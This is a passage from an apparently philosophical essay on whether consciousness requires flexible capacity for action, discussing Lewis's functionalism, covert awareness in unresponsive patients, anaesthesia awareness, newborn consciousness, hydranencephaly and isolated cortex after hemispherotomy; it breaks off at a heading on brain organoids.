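After behaviourism, many philosophers turned to functionalism, which Block describes as something like a new incarnation of it. Functionalists also define a mental state by what it does, but they include its effects on other mental states. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) defines a mental state as whatever occupies a certain causal role, with the right connections to sensory stimuli, bodily movements and other mental states. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince and want it to stop.

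Lewis tested this definition against two invented cases in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). The first is a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has unusual effects. It makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to prevent the pain. The second is a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects, although his body works differently from ours and contains nothing like human nerve cells. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain.

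Lewis's solution is that someone is in pain if they are in the state that occupies the role of pain in the appropriate population. He gives four considerations for choosing this population.

1. It should perhaps be us, since "pain" is our word.
2. It should be a population that the individual belongs to.
3. He should preferably not be exceptional in it.
4. It should be a natural kind, such as a species.

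For an ordinary human being, all four give the same answer. The Martian is in pain because his state has the role of pain among Martians. The madman is in pain because his state has that role among human beings, even though it doesn't have it in him, as Lewis (1983) explains again in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. Similarly, a heart is an organ that pumps blood, but one that has stopped is still a heart because organs like it pump blood in other animals of the same species.

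A state can therefore be defined by its typical role and still occur in someone in whom it doesn't play that role. Lewis's theory fits the weaker version of the capacity claim, that consciousness occurs only in *kinds* of creature that are flexible when healthy and grown. A functionalist can accept that any number of brain-damaged individuals are conscious without giving up the definition.

It is much harder for Lewis to accept that there could be pain in a species where no state has ever played the role of pain, even if its members have nerve cells that fire exactly as ours do when we are in pain. Three of the four considerations favour judging the members by what plays the role in their own species. Nothing does, so none of them is in pain. Only the first consideration favours judging them by what plays the role in human beings, and Lewis can't let it outweigh the others, or the Martian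 wouldn't be in pain either. Lewis discusses a similar case, of a being that is mad, alien and the only one of its kind. He decides that it could not be in pain, though he admits that he might at first have thought it could.

But Lewis's theory also makes whether a person is in pain depend on other people. Suppose a plague kills everyone except the madman and a few others like him. He is no longer exceptional, so his state may no longer count as pain, although nothing in his body has changed. It is hard to believe that other people's deaths could end his pain. Lewis could avoid this by counting past members of the species. But then a state that played pain's usual causal role in a lineage's ancestors might still be pain in their living descendants, even if it lost that role throughout the lineage long ago.

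At the end of the paper, Lewis answers the objection that he has only explained when to use the word "pain" and has left out the feeling. He replies that pain *is* a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how that state feels. He adds that anyone who denies that causal role matters to how a state feels needs an independent reason to think it doesn't matter to whether the state is pain. The plague seems to provide such a reason, at least against letting a state's role in other people decide whether it is pain.

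Lewis does connect experience with ability in his 1983 postscript to the paper. He argues that knowing what it is like to taste Vegemite, a yeast spread, consists of abilities, such as the ability to recognise the taste, imagine it, or predict whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. His view doesn't imply that a creature needs these abilities to taste Vegemite. People gain them by tasting it, and a creature without a memory could presumably taste it without gaining them.

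### How science revises a concept

Scientists often first identify something by its surface signs and later discover what causes them. In Putnam's example, doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms and then discovered that a virus caused it. They concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio, because they didn't have the virus. Doctors could also discover that someone with none of the textbook symptoms did have it.

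Putnam thinks "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for the symptoms, whatever it turned out to be. Some philosophers would say instead that the doctors had changed the meaning of the word, but Putnam thinks this misdescribes what doctors said before the discovery. If "polio" had meant the set of symptoms, a doctor who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong, because some patients had the symptoms for other reasons. A doctor who suspected that a patient with every symptom might not have polio would have been contradicting himself.

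If "pain" works in the same way, it means the feeling that normally causes wincing and groaning. Scientists could then discover it in a being that does neither. Putnam describes how they might do this on the X-world. Finding the electrical pattern that accompanies pain in human brains wouldn't be enough, because X-worlders' brains might be different. Suppose, though, that human brains gave off waves that a simple code turned into English sentences, and that these sentences matched what people said they were thinking. If the same code turned an X-worlder's waves into complaints about an intolerable pain, the result could hardly be an accident. Astronomers reason similarly when they infer from the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, though nobody has tested a sample from the sun.

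Putnam's rule is that we should conclude that a being is in pain if it is like a human in pain in every respect known to be relevant, and there is no reason to suspect that anything else is relevant. The rule works well for X-worlders, who may have brains just like ours. It is much less useful for a worm, which differs from us in many ways, because nobody knows which of those differences matter.

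Churchland (1983), in *Consciousness: The Transmutation of a Concept*, applies this kind of revision to consciousness itself. People used to determine an animal's sex by its genitals, until molecular biologists found that an animal with two X chromosomes can have male genitals. Churchland thinks that a person's ability to report a stimulus is a similarly provisional test of whether she was conscious of it. She says scientists should use this test until neuroscience offers a better one, but shouldn't assume that it applies to animals or to people without language. She also doubts that a definition could protect the old criterion, since defining physical space as Euclidean didn't stop Einstein from overturning that view.

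Churchland applies the same doubts to control, which she suggests may be "only incidentally and occasionally connected with awareness". One of her examples is a 1944 study of blind people who were good at avoiding obstacles. Many of them thought they could feel changes in air pressure on their faces, but they lost the ability completely when the experimenters blocked their ears, so they must have been using echoes without realising it. Their mistake about how they controlled their movements is a good reason not to trust introspection about what consciousness does, although these people had plenty of abilities.

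Revising a concept doesn't always remove the criterion people first used to apply it. Before anyone knew about antibodies, people noticed that measles survivors didn't catch the disease again, and called them immune. Biologists have since discovered a great deal about how immunity works, but "immune" still means resistant to the disease, so someone who has plenty of antibodies and still catches measles is not immune to it.

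If neuroscientists find that experience depends on a type of activity that can continue in a brain that controls nothing, behaviour will be like the symptoms of polio, a useful sign that is sometimes missing. If they find instead that global workspace theory is right, consciousness will be more like immunity, because the revised concept will still include a connection with control, though that connection might involve little flexibility in a very small workspace.

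The signs of consciousness may also not all indicate the same thing. Churchland suggests that conscious states, like gems, might not form a natural kind. Diamonds and rubies are both gems, but diamonds are carbon and burn if they get hot enough, while rubies are mostly aluminium oxide and don't burn. Whether a gem burns therefore depends on which gem it is. Similarly, if what we call consciousness is several things and only some of them depend on flexible control, there may be no single answer to whether conscious beings must be flexible.

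### When no behaviour could ever count

One can reject behaviourism without going as far as Strawson. Putnam reviewed *Mental Reality* for the London Review of Books and praised its clarity and originality, but disagreed with it "wholly or in large part". His own earlier paper kept a closer connection between pain and behaviour. Putnam thinks people can talk about pain as they do only because pains normally cause certain responses.

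Shanahan defends a still closer connection between behaviour and consciousness, which he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. People learn to use the word "conscious" in their dealings with other people and with animals, whose behaviour gives them reasons to apply it or not. Shanahan thinks that if no behaviour could count for or against something's being conscious, the word no longer has a use, and there is no further question about whether the thing is really conscious. On this view, we can't explain what we mean by calling it conscious just by saying that it feels what we feel when we are cold. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock here, which doesn't tell us what would make it five o'clock on the sun.

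This is a serious objection to the reduced Weather Watcher. If all we can say about it is that it feels cold, and nothing could ever give us a reason to believe or doubt this, we may not have described a possibility at all.

Putnam answers that this confuses what people need in order to talk about pain with what must be true for pain to exist. If nobody had ever winced or groaned, nobody would have had the word "pain", but people might still have been in pain. Similarly, dinosaurs had diseases long before anyone existed to name those diseases. Putnam also doubts that a story can be free of contradiction and still be absurd in some deeper way. Philosophers' favourite example of such a story was that everything doubled in size last night, which they called meaningless because every ruler would have doubled too. Putnam points out that this suggestion is testable, because if the speed of light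 stayed the same, light would now seem to travel at half its former speed.

Shanahan could accept most of this. The waves from an X-worlder's brain are evidence of pain only because the same code works for ordinary people, who can say what they are thinking. Behaviour is therefore still relevant to whether an X-worlder is in pain, though it is other people's behaviour. Putnam and Shanahan only have to disagree about beings for which there could never be even this indirect evidence.

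The Wittgensteinian view also doesn't support the capacity claim, because it doesn't require the behaviour to be complex, varied or new. Wittgenstein wrote that it is hard to make sense of a stone having sensations, but that the difficulty disappears when we look at a wriggling fly. Wriggling takes very little flexible capacity. The view is a much greater problem for anyone who thinks that a motionless object could be conscious because of its internal structure, since the object would have no behaviour that could count for or against this.

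## Conscious people who cannot act

Weather Watchers are imaginary, but some real people can do almost as little. In locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, a person is awake and thinks clearly but can move little except the eyes. Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, give the example of the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who dictated a memoir by blinking his left eye. If he had lost the use of that eyelid too, he would have been completely locked in.

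Doctors long treated behaviour as decisive evidence of whether another group of patients was conscious. People in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness at the bedside. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026) quotes a 1994 task force of medical societies that declared such patients "unaware and insensate", and so unable to feel pain. In 2006, a brain scan gave doctors a strong reason to doubt this.

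### Imagining tennis

In 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned a young woman with this diagnosis using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are active. They asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her house at others. As in healthy volunteers, imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the house activated areas involved in finding one's way.

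Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might produce this activity automatically, without the patient understanding the request. Owen's group replied that the activity lasted the full thirty seconds, until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word would soon fade. That is a good reply, but the evidence comes from only one patient.

Martin Monti and colleagues gave the same tasks to 54 patients in 2010, and five succeeded. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the five were in a vegetative state and the other three, who showed slight and inconsistent signs of awareness, were in a minimally conscious state. The scanner wasn't always essential to detect awareness. Hawkins mentions a patient diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness who passed the scan and then showed signs of awareness in a more thorough bedside examination.

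One of the five also answered questions in the scanner, although nobody managed to communicate with him at the bedside. Researchers told him to imagine tennis for one answer and the house for the other, then asked about his family, for example whether his father's name was Alexander. He got five out of six right, and the scan showed no clear answer to the sixth. Someone guessing would get five such answers right only once in 32 attempts. This is better evidence than the original tennis response, because his brain activity depended on the true answer and not on the words he had just heard.

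In some patients, researchers can see what has gone wrong. *What names for covert awareness?* describes a covertly aware patient with damage to the connection between the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. This damage probably prevented the patient from moving on command. A patient may also fail to obey a command because they cannot hear it. Other patients may be moving too slightly for anyone to notice. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) uses video analysis to look for such movements.

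### How common covert awareness is

The largest study is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). Six centres collected data on 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. Every patient had a standard bedside examination and, within a week of it, a brain test using functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp recording the brain's electrical activity), or both. The commands in the brain tests included imagining tennis and imagining opening and closing a hand. To reduce bias, the bedside examiners did not know the results of the brain tests, and computer programs analysed the recordings. The centres had also tried their methods on healthy volunteers, of whom 70–100% responded.

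| Bedside result | Patients | Responded on MRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, no visible response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visible response to commands, or intelligible speech | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The first two rows show the study's best-known result: of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. Hawkins applies this figure to patients in a vegetative state, but many of the 241 were minimally conscious and might, for instance, follow a moving object with their eyes. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, the figure is 20%, not far above the 14–17% that Schnakers and colleagues cite from earlier meta-analyses.

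The bottom row shows how much the tests miss, since 62% of these patients failed even though nearly all of them could visibly do what someone asked. Hawkins describes a woman in another study who failed a similar scan, later recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

The tests can also give false positives. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings made when nobody had given the patients any commands. Seven analyses classed 0–7% of ordinary hospital patients as responding. The other three classed 14–23% of them as responding, along with 12–27% of patients who were in a coma a day after their hearts had stopped.

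The analysis with the 23% rate overstated the evidence by treating several measurements taken during one command as independent. When the researchers corrected this, the rate among new patients fell below 1%, and the analysis still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between rest and imagined movement. Repeating a test also makes a false positive more likely. Under one lenient rule, 14% of patients had a false positive after one run, and 63% had at least one after seven.

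Gorenshtein and colleagues stress that their results don't show that any patient in the original studies was a false positive. They had to reconstruct the methods from publications, and a second reconstruction of two of them gave quite different results. Still, some centres in Bodien and colleagues' study compared EEG power spectra, the same general approach as the analysis that treated repeated measurements as independent.

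A small calculation shows how much these errors matter. Let q be the proportion of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state who could really follow commands, s the proportion of able patients who test positive, and f the proportion of unable patients who do. Then

0.20 = sq + f(1 − q), so q = (0.20 − f) / (s − f).

Suppose s is 0.38, as in the bottom row of the table. If the tests never gave false positives, about 53% of these patients could follow commands. That figure would fall to 45% if the false-positive rate f were 5%, to 36% if f were 10%, and to zero if f were 20%. So the true share could be much higher or much lower than the headline figure.

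There are other reasons not to rely on the exact percentage. The rate varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and there was little agreement between MRI and EEG results on which patients had responded. The patients weren't a random sample, since many had survived for months and had families who brought them to a research hospital.

The existence of covert awareness is much harder to doubt. The answers one man gave about his family are unlikely to be lucky errors in the test. Hawkins also cites a study of unresponsive patients. A year after their injury, those who had tested positive were over four times as likely as the others to be able to manage without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day. Random errors wouldn't predict recovery, although milder brain damage might explain both the positive tests and the better outcomes.

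### The perturbational complexity index

A patient who can't understand language will fail any test that uses commands, even if she is conscious. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of consciousness that don't require cooperation. One candidate was the P300, a brain wave that follows an unexpected stimulus, but Tononi and Koch point out that it is missing in some brain-damaged patients who can communicate. A better sign is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complicated the brain's response is to a small jolt.

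1. Researchers hold a magnetic coil against the patient's head. A brief pulse makes the neurons beneath it fire.
2. EEG electrodes record how the activity spreads over roughly the next 300 milliseconds. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes a version with 62 channels.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the signals came from and fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where the pulse clearly changed the activity and 0 everywhere else.
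4. The computer compresses the table, much as a program shrinks a file, by counting how many distinct pieces it needs to rebuild it. A string of sixteen zeros takes two pieces, a single zero and an instruction to keep copying it. The irregular string 0110100111000101 takes seven.
5. The researchers compare the result with a threshold.

If the table has L entries and takes c pieces, and a proportion p of its entries are 1s, the index is

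c log₂L / (LH), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Dividing by LH corrects for the size of the table and the number of 1s in it, so that a large, completely random table would score about 1. The index is low if the pulse affects only the area near the coil or makes the whole cortex do the same thing. It is high only if different areas influence one another and still respond in different ways.

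In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, healthy awake people scored between 0.32 and 0.64, while the patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome scored between 0.13 and 0.30. The difference seems to arise because the patients' neurons briefly fall silent after the pulse, as neurons do in deep sleep, and this interrupts the spread of activity. Complexity stopped growing after about 197 milliseconds in the patients, compared with 272 in the healthy group.

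Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the threshold in 2016 by testing 150 people who could say what they had experienced. Some were awake, and others were asleep or under anaesthesia and described any experiences when they woke up. A threshold of 0.31 separated those who were awake or reported an experience from those who reported none. The researchers then applied it to patients who couldn't report anything. It classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, along with 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state.

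The pulse acts directly on the cortex, so the patient doesn't have to hear, understand, try or move during the test. Similarly, a thermometer, once calibrated, can detect a fever in a baby who can't say she feels hot.

But we know temperature is the same thing in a baby as in an adult, whereas nobody has independently checked that 0.31 means the same in a badly damaged brain as in a healthy one. Some of the people who reported nothing after deep sleep may also have had experiences and forgotten them. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), a review by international experts, still gives behaviour as the clinical standard.

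The nine patients in a vegetative state who scored above the threshold matter most for the capacity claim. They may be like the man who answered questions, able to think but not to show it, or they may have experiences without being able to do anything complex, even in their heads. The index can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't measure what a person can do.

### Dreams and the isolated forearm

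Dreamers are also conscious without acting, and Koch and Tononi add that most of their muscles are paralysed. In 2021, Karen Konkoly and colleagues provided some evidence against the sceptical view that people invent their dreams as they wake up. They questioned people who were asleep and knew that they were dreaming. The dreamers answered with signals agreed beforehand, mostly eye movements, which escape the paralysis. Some solved simple sums, such as eight minus six. The dreamers answered correctly in only 18% of 158 attempts and usually didn't respond, but a person who answers during a dream isn't inventing the whole dream afterwards.

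So at least some dreamers can handle a new task. Most dreams aren't like this, and a sleeper may experience only a colour or a snatch of music. Whether she has flexible capacity then depends on what we mean by having a capacity. A sleeping translator can speak Portuguese in the sense that she will if you wake her, but she can't speak it while asleep. If the capacity claim uses the first sense, dreamers aren't counterexamples. But the claim then allows a person to have experiences without using her flexible abilities, which makes it less likely that experience consists in using them.

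General anaesthesia raises a similar problem. Surgeons often need the patient's muscles to be slack, so anaesthetists give a paralysing drug, and a patient who woke up during the operation couldn't tell anyone. Michael Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique in 1977 to deal with this. Before injecting the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of the hand. A patient who wakes up can then squeeze the anaesthetist's fingers when asked.

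Robert Sanders and colleagues used the technique on 260 patients in 2017, and about 5% responded to a command shortly after the anaesthetist put in a breathing tube. Far fewer patients remember anything about their operations; common estimates are one or two in a thousand. Asking patients afterwards would therefore miss most of those who respond.

What these patients experience is less certain. The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit points out that they rarely move the free hand unprompted, even though a surgeon may be cutting into them. He suggests that they may register what is happening without finding it distressing. Squeezing a hand on request could even be automatic, like turning over in bed when your partner nudges you. That is harder to believe when a patient correctly follows an instruction such as "squeeze twice if you are in pain", because she has to understand a condition and check whether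 it holds.

If these patients are conscious, they are closer to an exception to the capacity claim than the patients who imagine tennis. Dehaene and Naccache say that starting an intentional action unprompted requires consciousness, and these patients hardly seem to do it. But a patient who can follow a conditional instruction still has some flexible capacity, and the drugs may have suppressed her initiative for only an hour.

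### What the silent patients can still do

Covert awareness refutes any rule that requires observed behaviour, but like locked-in syndrome, it does not refute the capacity claim. The tennis task is quite demanding, because the patient has to understand a sentence, remember it, form the right mental image and hold it until told to stop. Bodien and colleagues think this probably takes more short-term memory, attention and persistence than obeying a single command at the bedside. Answering questions takes even more. Few people have ever had to imagine tennis to mean "yes", so the man who did it was dealing with a new situation.

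Researchers also define the condition by these abilities. Schnakers and colleagues surveyed 96 experts because earlier publications had used 25 different labels for it. The experts preferred "covert awareness" and agreed that it describes patients who may be able to follow commands or communicate "by modulating their own neural activity". On this definition, a patient who lay in pain but couldn't follow any instruction would not count as covertly aware. Finding more covertly aware patients in this sense therefore can't produce an exception to the capacity claim.

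An exception to the capacity claim is more likely to be found among the patients who fail these tests. In Bodien and colleagues' study, 181 of the 241 patients with no visible response to commands had no detectable response in their brains either. Of these, 69 were minimally conscious by the bedside criteria, so doctors already regard them as having some awareness, sometimes only because their eyes follow a moving mirror. Some of the 181 probably understood the task but fell asleep or lost concentration. Others may have felt nothing. Some may have been in pain, with too much of the brain destroyed to understand a request or carry out a plan. The tests give the same result for all three groups, but only the third would count against the capacity claim.

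## Newborns, damaged brains and isolated brain tissue

When an unresponsive patient fails a brain test, doctors can't tell whether the patient's capacity for thought is hidden or gone. There is less doubt about newborns, who almost certainly can't make plans, so they are a better test of the capacity claim than unresponsive adults. So are children born without most of the brain's outer layer, and pieces of brain tissue with no working connection to a body. But the less a being resembles an ordinary adult, the harder it is to show that it has any experiences, even if it clearly has little or no flexible capacity.

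### Surgery on newborns

Until the 1980s, many doctors believed that newborns could not feel pain because their nervous systems were too immature, and that their crying and flinching were reflexes. Surgeons often operated on premature babies with only nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a drug that paralysed the muscles, so a baby in severe pain could not have cried or moved.

Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues tested this practice in a small trial published in 1987. Sixteen premature babies needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. The researchers randomly chose eight to receive fentanyl, a strong painkiller, as well as the usual two drugs. The other eight had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications afterwards. Anand also reviewed the wider evidence with Paul Hickey that year, and the trial and the review helped persuade doctors that newborns need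 proper anaesthesia.

The trial showed that the painkiller protected the babies, which was reason enough to use it. It didn't prove that they felt anything, since stress hormones can also rise during surgery in a completely unconscious adult. The earlier doctors had inferred from newborns' immaturity that they couldn't suffer, and people who accept the capacity claim could easily make a similar inference.

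### The evidence that newborns are conscious

*Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) concludes from four kinds of evidence that consciousness is probably present in early infancy and may begin before birth. But some theorists still think consciousness requires mental abilities that children don't have before their first birthday.

One is the brain's response to a broken pattern. Suppose a baby repeatedly hears three low tones followed by a high one. The baby's brain comes to expect the high tone, even though it differs from the three before it. The brain will then react to four low tones only if it has learned the larger pattern. Adults typically produce a particular late brain wave when they consciously notice such a change, and newborns produce a similar one. However, Joel Frohlich, one of the reviewers, reports in *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery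 of infant consciousness* that fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy also seem to learn sequences of tones and react when a tone breaks the pattern. Either these fetuses are conscious or the reaction doesn't require consciousness, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The second kind of evidence is about how brain areas work together. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* (Hu, Cusack and Naci, 2022) found that full-term babies already have the main features of the networks that combine information from different senses and from more advanced processing. These networks must still change a great deal before they resemble an adult's.

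The evidence from attention and from combining the senses comes largely from older babies. Adults looking for two pictures in a rapid stream tend to miss the second if it follows too soon after the first. *Dynamics of the attentional blink in preverbal infants* (Leroy, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, the attentional blink, as reflecting a bottleneck in access to a central workspace. Babies of three to five months have a longer blink than adults, which suggests that their workspace is slow. By four months, the lip movements babies see also affect the speech sounds they hear. But babies change a lot in four months, so neither result is much evidence about newborns.

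Other evidence has been taken to suggest that young babies don't yet see consciously. An adult can fail to see a briefly shown object because another shape masks it, but babies under about seven months can still perceive the object. Some theorists think masking works by interrupting feedback between areas of the visual system, so young babies may lack this feedback. On the theory that conscious vision consists in such feedback, this suggests that they lack conscious vision too. It would be odd, though, to treat babies' ability to perceive an object that adults miss as clear evidence that they see nothing consciously.

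Most specialists agree with Bayne and his colleagues. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned people attending two conferences in 2025. Of the 247 who replied, 75% thought newborns are typically conscious, 9% thought they aren't and the rest were undecided. Only 6% thought consciousness begins at six months or later. The survey is limited because fewer than a quarter of the registered participants replied. Some answers also seem inconsistent, since 87% of respondents thought newborns have sensory experience, but at least 29 of them didn't say that newborns are conscious. Still, it is highly plausible that newborns are conscious, even if nobody has established it beyond dispute.

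### Whether newborns have flexible capacity

Newborns can do more than they appear to. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave babies less than three days old a dummy connected to a tape recorder. For some babies, longer pauses between bursts of sucking turned on a recording of their mother's voice, and shorter pauses turned on another woman's. For others it was the reverse. The babies adjusted their pauses to hear their mothers more often.

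No baby had ever had to work a tape recorder by sucking, so the situation was new, and these babies varied their behaviour to suit it, though what they did wasn't complex. Newborns therefore have some flexible capacity if a little variation and learning is enough, but not if a being must also carry out tasks with many parts that depend on each other. Unlike an undemanding version of the capacity claim, a demanding version implies that newborns aren't conscious, which makes it hard to defend.

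Being able to acquire an ability is different from having it. Most English speakers could learn Portuguese, but that doesn't mean they can speak it now. Similarly, a defender of the capacity claim might say that a newborn already has the capacity because it will normally grow into an adult who plans and reasons, but this only shows that the newborn can acquire it. If potential abilities count, the claim also no longer implies anything about what a conscious being can do while it is conscious.

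Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also asked what kinds of experience newborns have. They found that 87% chose sensory experience and 87% chose feelings such as pleasure and distress, but only 35% chose the experience of acting and 24% the experience of thinking. Many specialists therefore find it natural to believe in a conscious life that consists mostly of sensations and feelings. Such a life need not be poorer than an adult's in every way. Frohlich explains that babies probably notice fewer things at once than adults, and more slowly, but can hear differences between foreign vowels that they no longer hear at about ten months.

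Fetuses late in pregnancy might be stronger counterexamples. In the survey, 44% thought consciousness begins between about 24 weeks of pregnancy and birth. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* supports roughly this starting date by noting that connections between the thalamus and the cortex form at around 25 weeks. A fetus of 26 weeks presumably has much less flexible capacity than a newborn, but the evidence that it has experiences is also much weaker.

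### Children born without most of the cortex

In a rare condition called hydranencephaly, a child is born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral hemispheres, often because a stroke or infection destroyed them in the womb. The brainstem, which controls breathing and wakefulness, usually remains. Many neurologists think consciousness depends on the cortex, the outer layer of the hemispheres, so they have expected these children to be in a permanent vegetative state.

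Alan Shewmon and two colleagues challenged this in 1999 by describing four children, aged 5 to 17, who had been born with little or no cortex. The children could tell familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones. They had some useful vision, liked particular music, showed appropriate emotions and learned simple associations. Shewmon argued that the usual diagnosis can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a child whom everyone treats as unaware gets little of the attention she needs to develop.

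In a 2007 paper, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker discussed similar observations from a week he spent with five families of children with hydranencephaly. The children smiled and laughed when they were enjoying themselves, and fussed or arched their backs when they weren't. When an adult they knew played with them, their response could build from a smile to great excitement. Some could kick at hanging objects to make a noise, or press a switch to start a favourite toy.

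Critics reply that most of these children still have scraps of cortex, which may explain their behavior. Merker answered that the surviving scraps are often in the area for vision and the areas for hearing are usually gone, yet the children tend to respond better to sounds than to sights. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that the scraps do nothing.

It is harder to tell whether any of this behaviour requires consciousness. Brainstem circuits can produce smiling and crying, and parents naturally see meaning in their child's face. But dismissing the behaviour because the children have no cortex assumes that consciousness needs a cortex, which is the point in dispute. That belief is based largely on people whose cortex was damaged after they had grown up with it. Shewmon suggested that a brainstem that develops without a cortex may take over some of the cortex's functions. If so, we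 can learn little from these children about adults whose cortex has been destroyed. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers' survey, 28% named lower parts of the brain as a main basis of consciousness in infants, so the idea that these parts can support experience isn't eccentric.

These children are therefore plausibly conscious, though this is less widely accepted than it is for newborns. They have very little flexible capacity, but the child with the switch has some, because she has learned what an unfamiliar device does and uses it to get what she wants.

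Merker's own theory also gives the defender some support. He thinks consciousness depends on the upper brainstem, where information about the surroundings, the body's needs and the available actions comes together so that the animal can decide what to do next. If he is right, consciousness does serve the control of action, but that control can be extremely simple. A child with hydranencephaly who could only cry and be soothed would be a better counterexample to the capacity claim than the child with the switch, but we would have much less reason to believe that she was conscious.

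### Cortex cut off by surgery

These children have a brainstem and almost no cortex. Other children have a large area of cortex that isn't connected to the brainstem. In 2020, the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether this disconnected cortex could be an "island of awareness", with a stream of experience that the senses don't affect and that can't influence behaviour. The experience might resemble a dream.

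All three later helped look for evidence of one. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied children with severe epilepsy that drugs couldn't control. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the connections between the diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain so that seizures can't spread. They leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact. The child stays conscious and often does well, but she can't tell anyone whether the isolated hemisphere has experiences, because the other hemisphere controls her speech.

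The study included ten children. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in three. The researchers compared EEG recordings taken while the children were awake, before the operation and between seven months and almost three years after it. After the operation, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves (fewer than two cycles a second) of a kind that normally appears in deep sleep.

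The researchers also measured the balance between slow and fast activity. In an EEG, the power P of the signal usually falls as the frequency f rises, roughly according to

P = k f^β, so log P = log k + β log f.

The number β is the spectral exponent. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if β is −3, it cuts the power to an eighth. A more negative exponent means slow activity is more dominant. Earlier studies had found that the exponent falls in deep sleep, in the vegetative state and under several anaesthetics, but not in people who dream under ketamine.

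In all ten children, the exponent in the isolated cortex was more negative after the operation than before. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children who had taken a nap, the isolated cortex fell, on average, between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), while the connected hemisphere looked awake. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links with the other side but did not slow down significantly, so the slowing in the isolated cortex probably came from losing its normal input from the brainstem and thalamus.

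Slow waves count against an island of awareness for two reasons. First, they reflect brief pauses in neural firing, which also seem to make brain activity less complex in unresponsive patients, and according to many theories, consciousness requires complex activity. Second, sleepers are less likely to report a dream if their EEG showed strong slow activity and little fast activity just before they woke.

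Slow waves in the isolated cortex don't settle whether it is conscious, as Colombo and colleagues emphasise. People woken from the deepest stage of sleep report some experience about 30% of the time, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. The capacity claim would also be false if the isolated cortex had even one brief experience, and the researchers analysed only about seven minutes of each recording on average. Scalp electrodes can also miss waking activity in a small area.

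The comparison with sleep isn't exact either. The waves in the isolated cortex were smaller and longer than those in normal deep sleep, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce. The tissue was also diseased, and its EEG slightly slow, before surgeons disconnected it, so a healthy isolated hemisphere might behave differently.

Brain scans had seemed more favourable to the idea. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of two children in which areas of the isolated hemisphere still worked together in networks. A computer program classified the pattern as most like that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more patients found that all the usual networks had survived, including one that is active when people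 daydream. The researchers interpreted this as a possible sign of an island of awareness. However, Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can also survive in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep. This also weakens the evidence from networks in newborns.

An isolated hemisphere could therefore conceivably have experiences, but the present evidence makes this unlikely. Researchers could test for experience better by measuring the tissue's perturbational complexity index, as they do with unresponsive patients. In some children the isolated cortex still receives signals about smell, so researchers could also check whether it distinguishes familiar smells from unfamiliar ones.

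Even if an island of awareness existed, it might still have flexible capacity. A healthy hemisphere can reason and plan, and one that stayed awake after losing its connections might go on doing so, like one of Strawson's Weather Watchers. To refute the capacity claim, the tissue would have to feel something while being unable to think, and it would have to be a conscious being in its own right. If its experiences belonged to the child, the conscious being would be someone who can talk, play and learn.

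### Brain organoids

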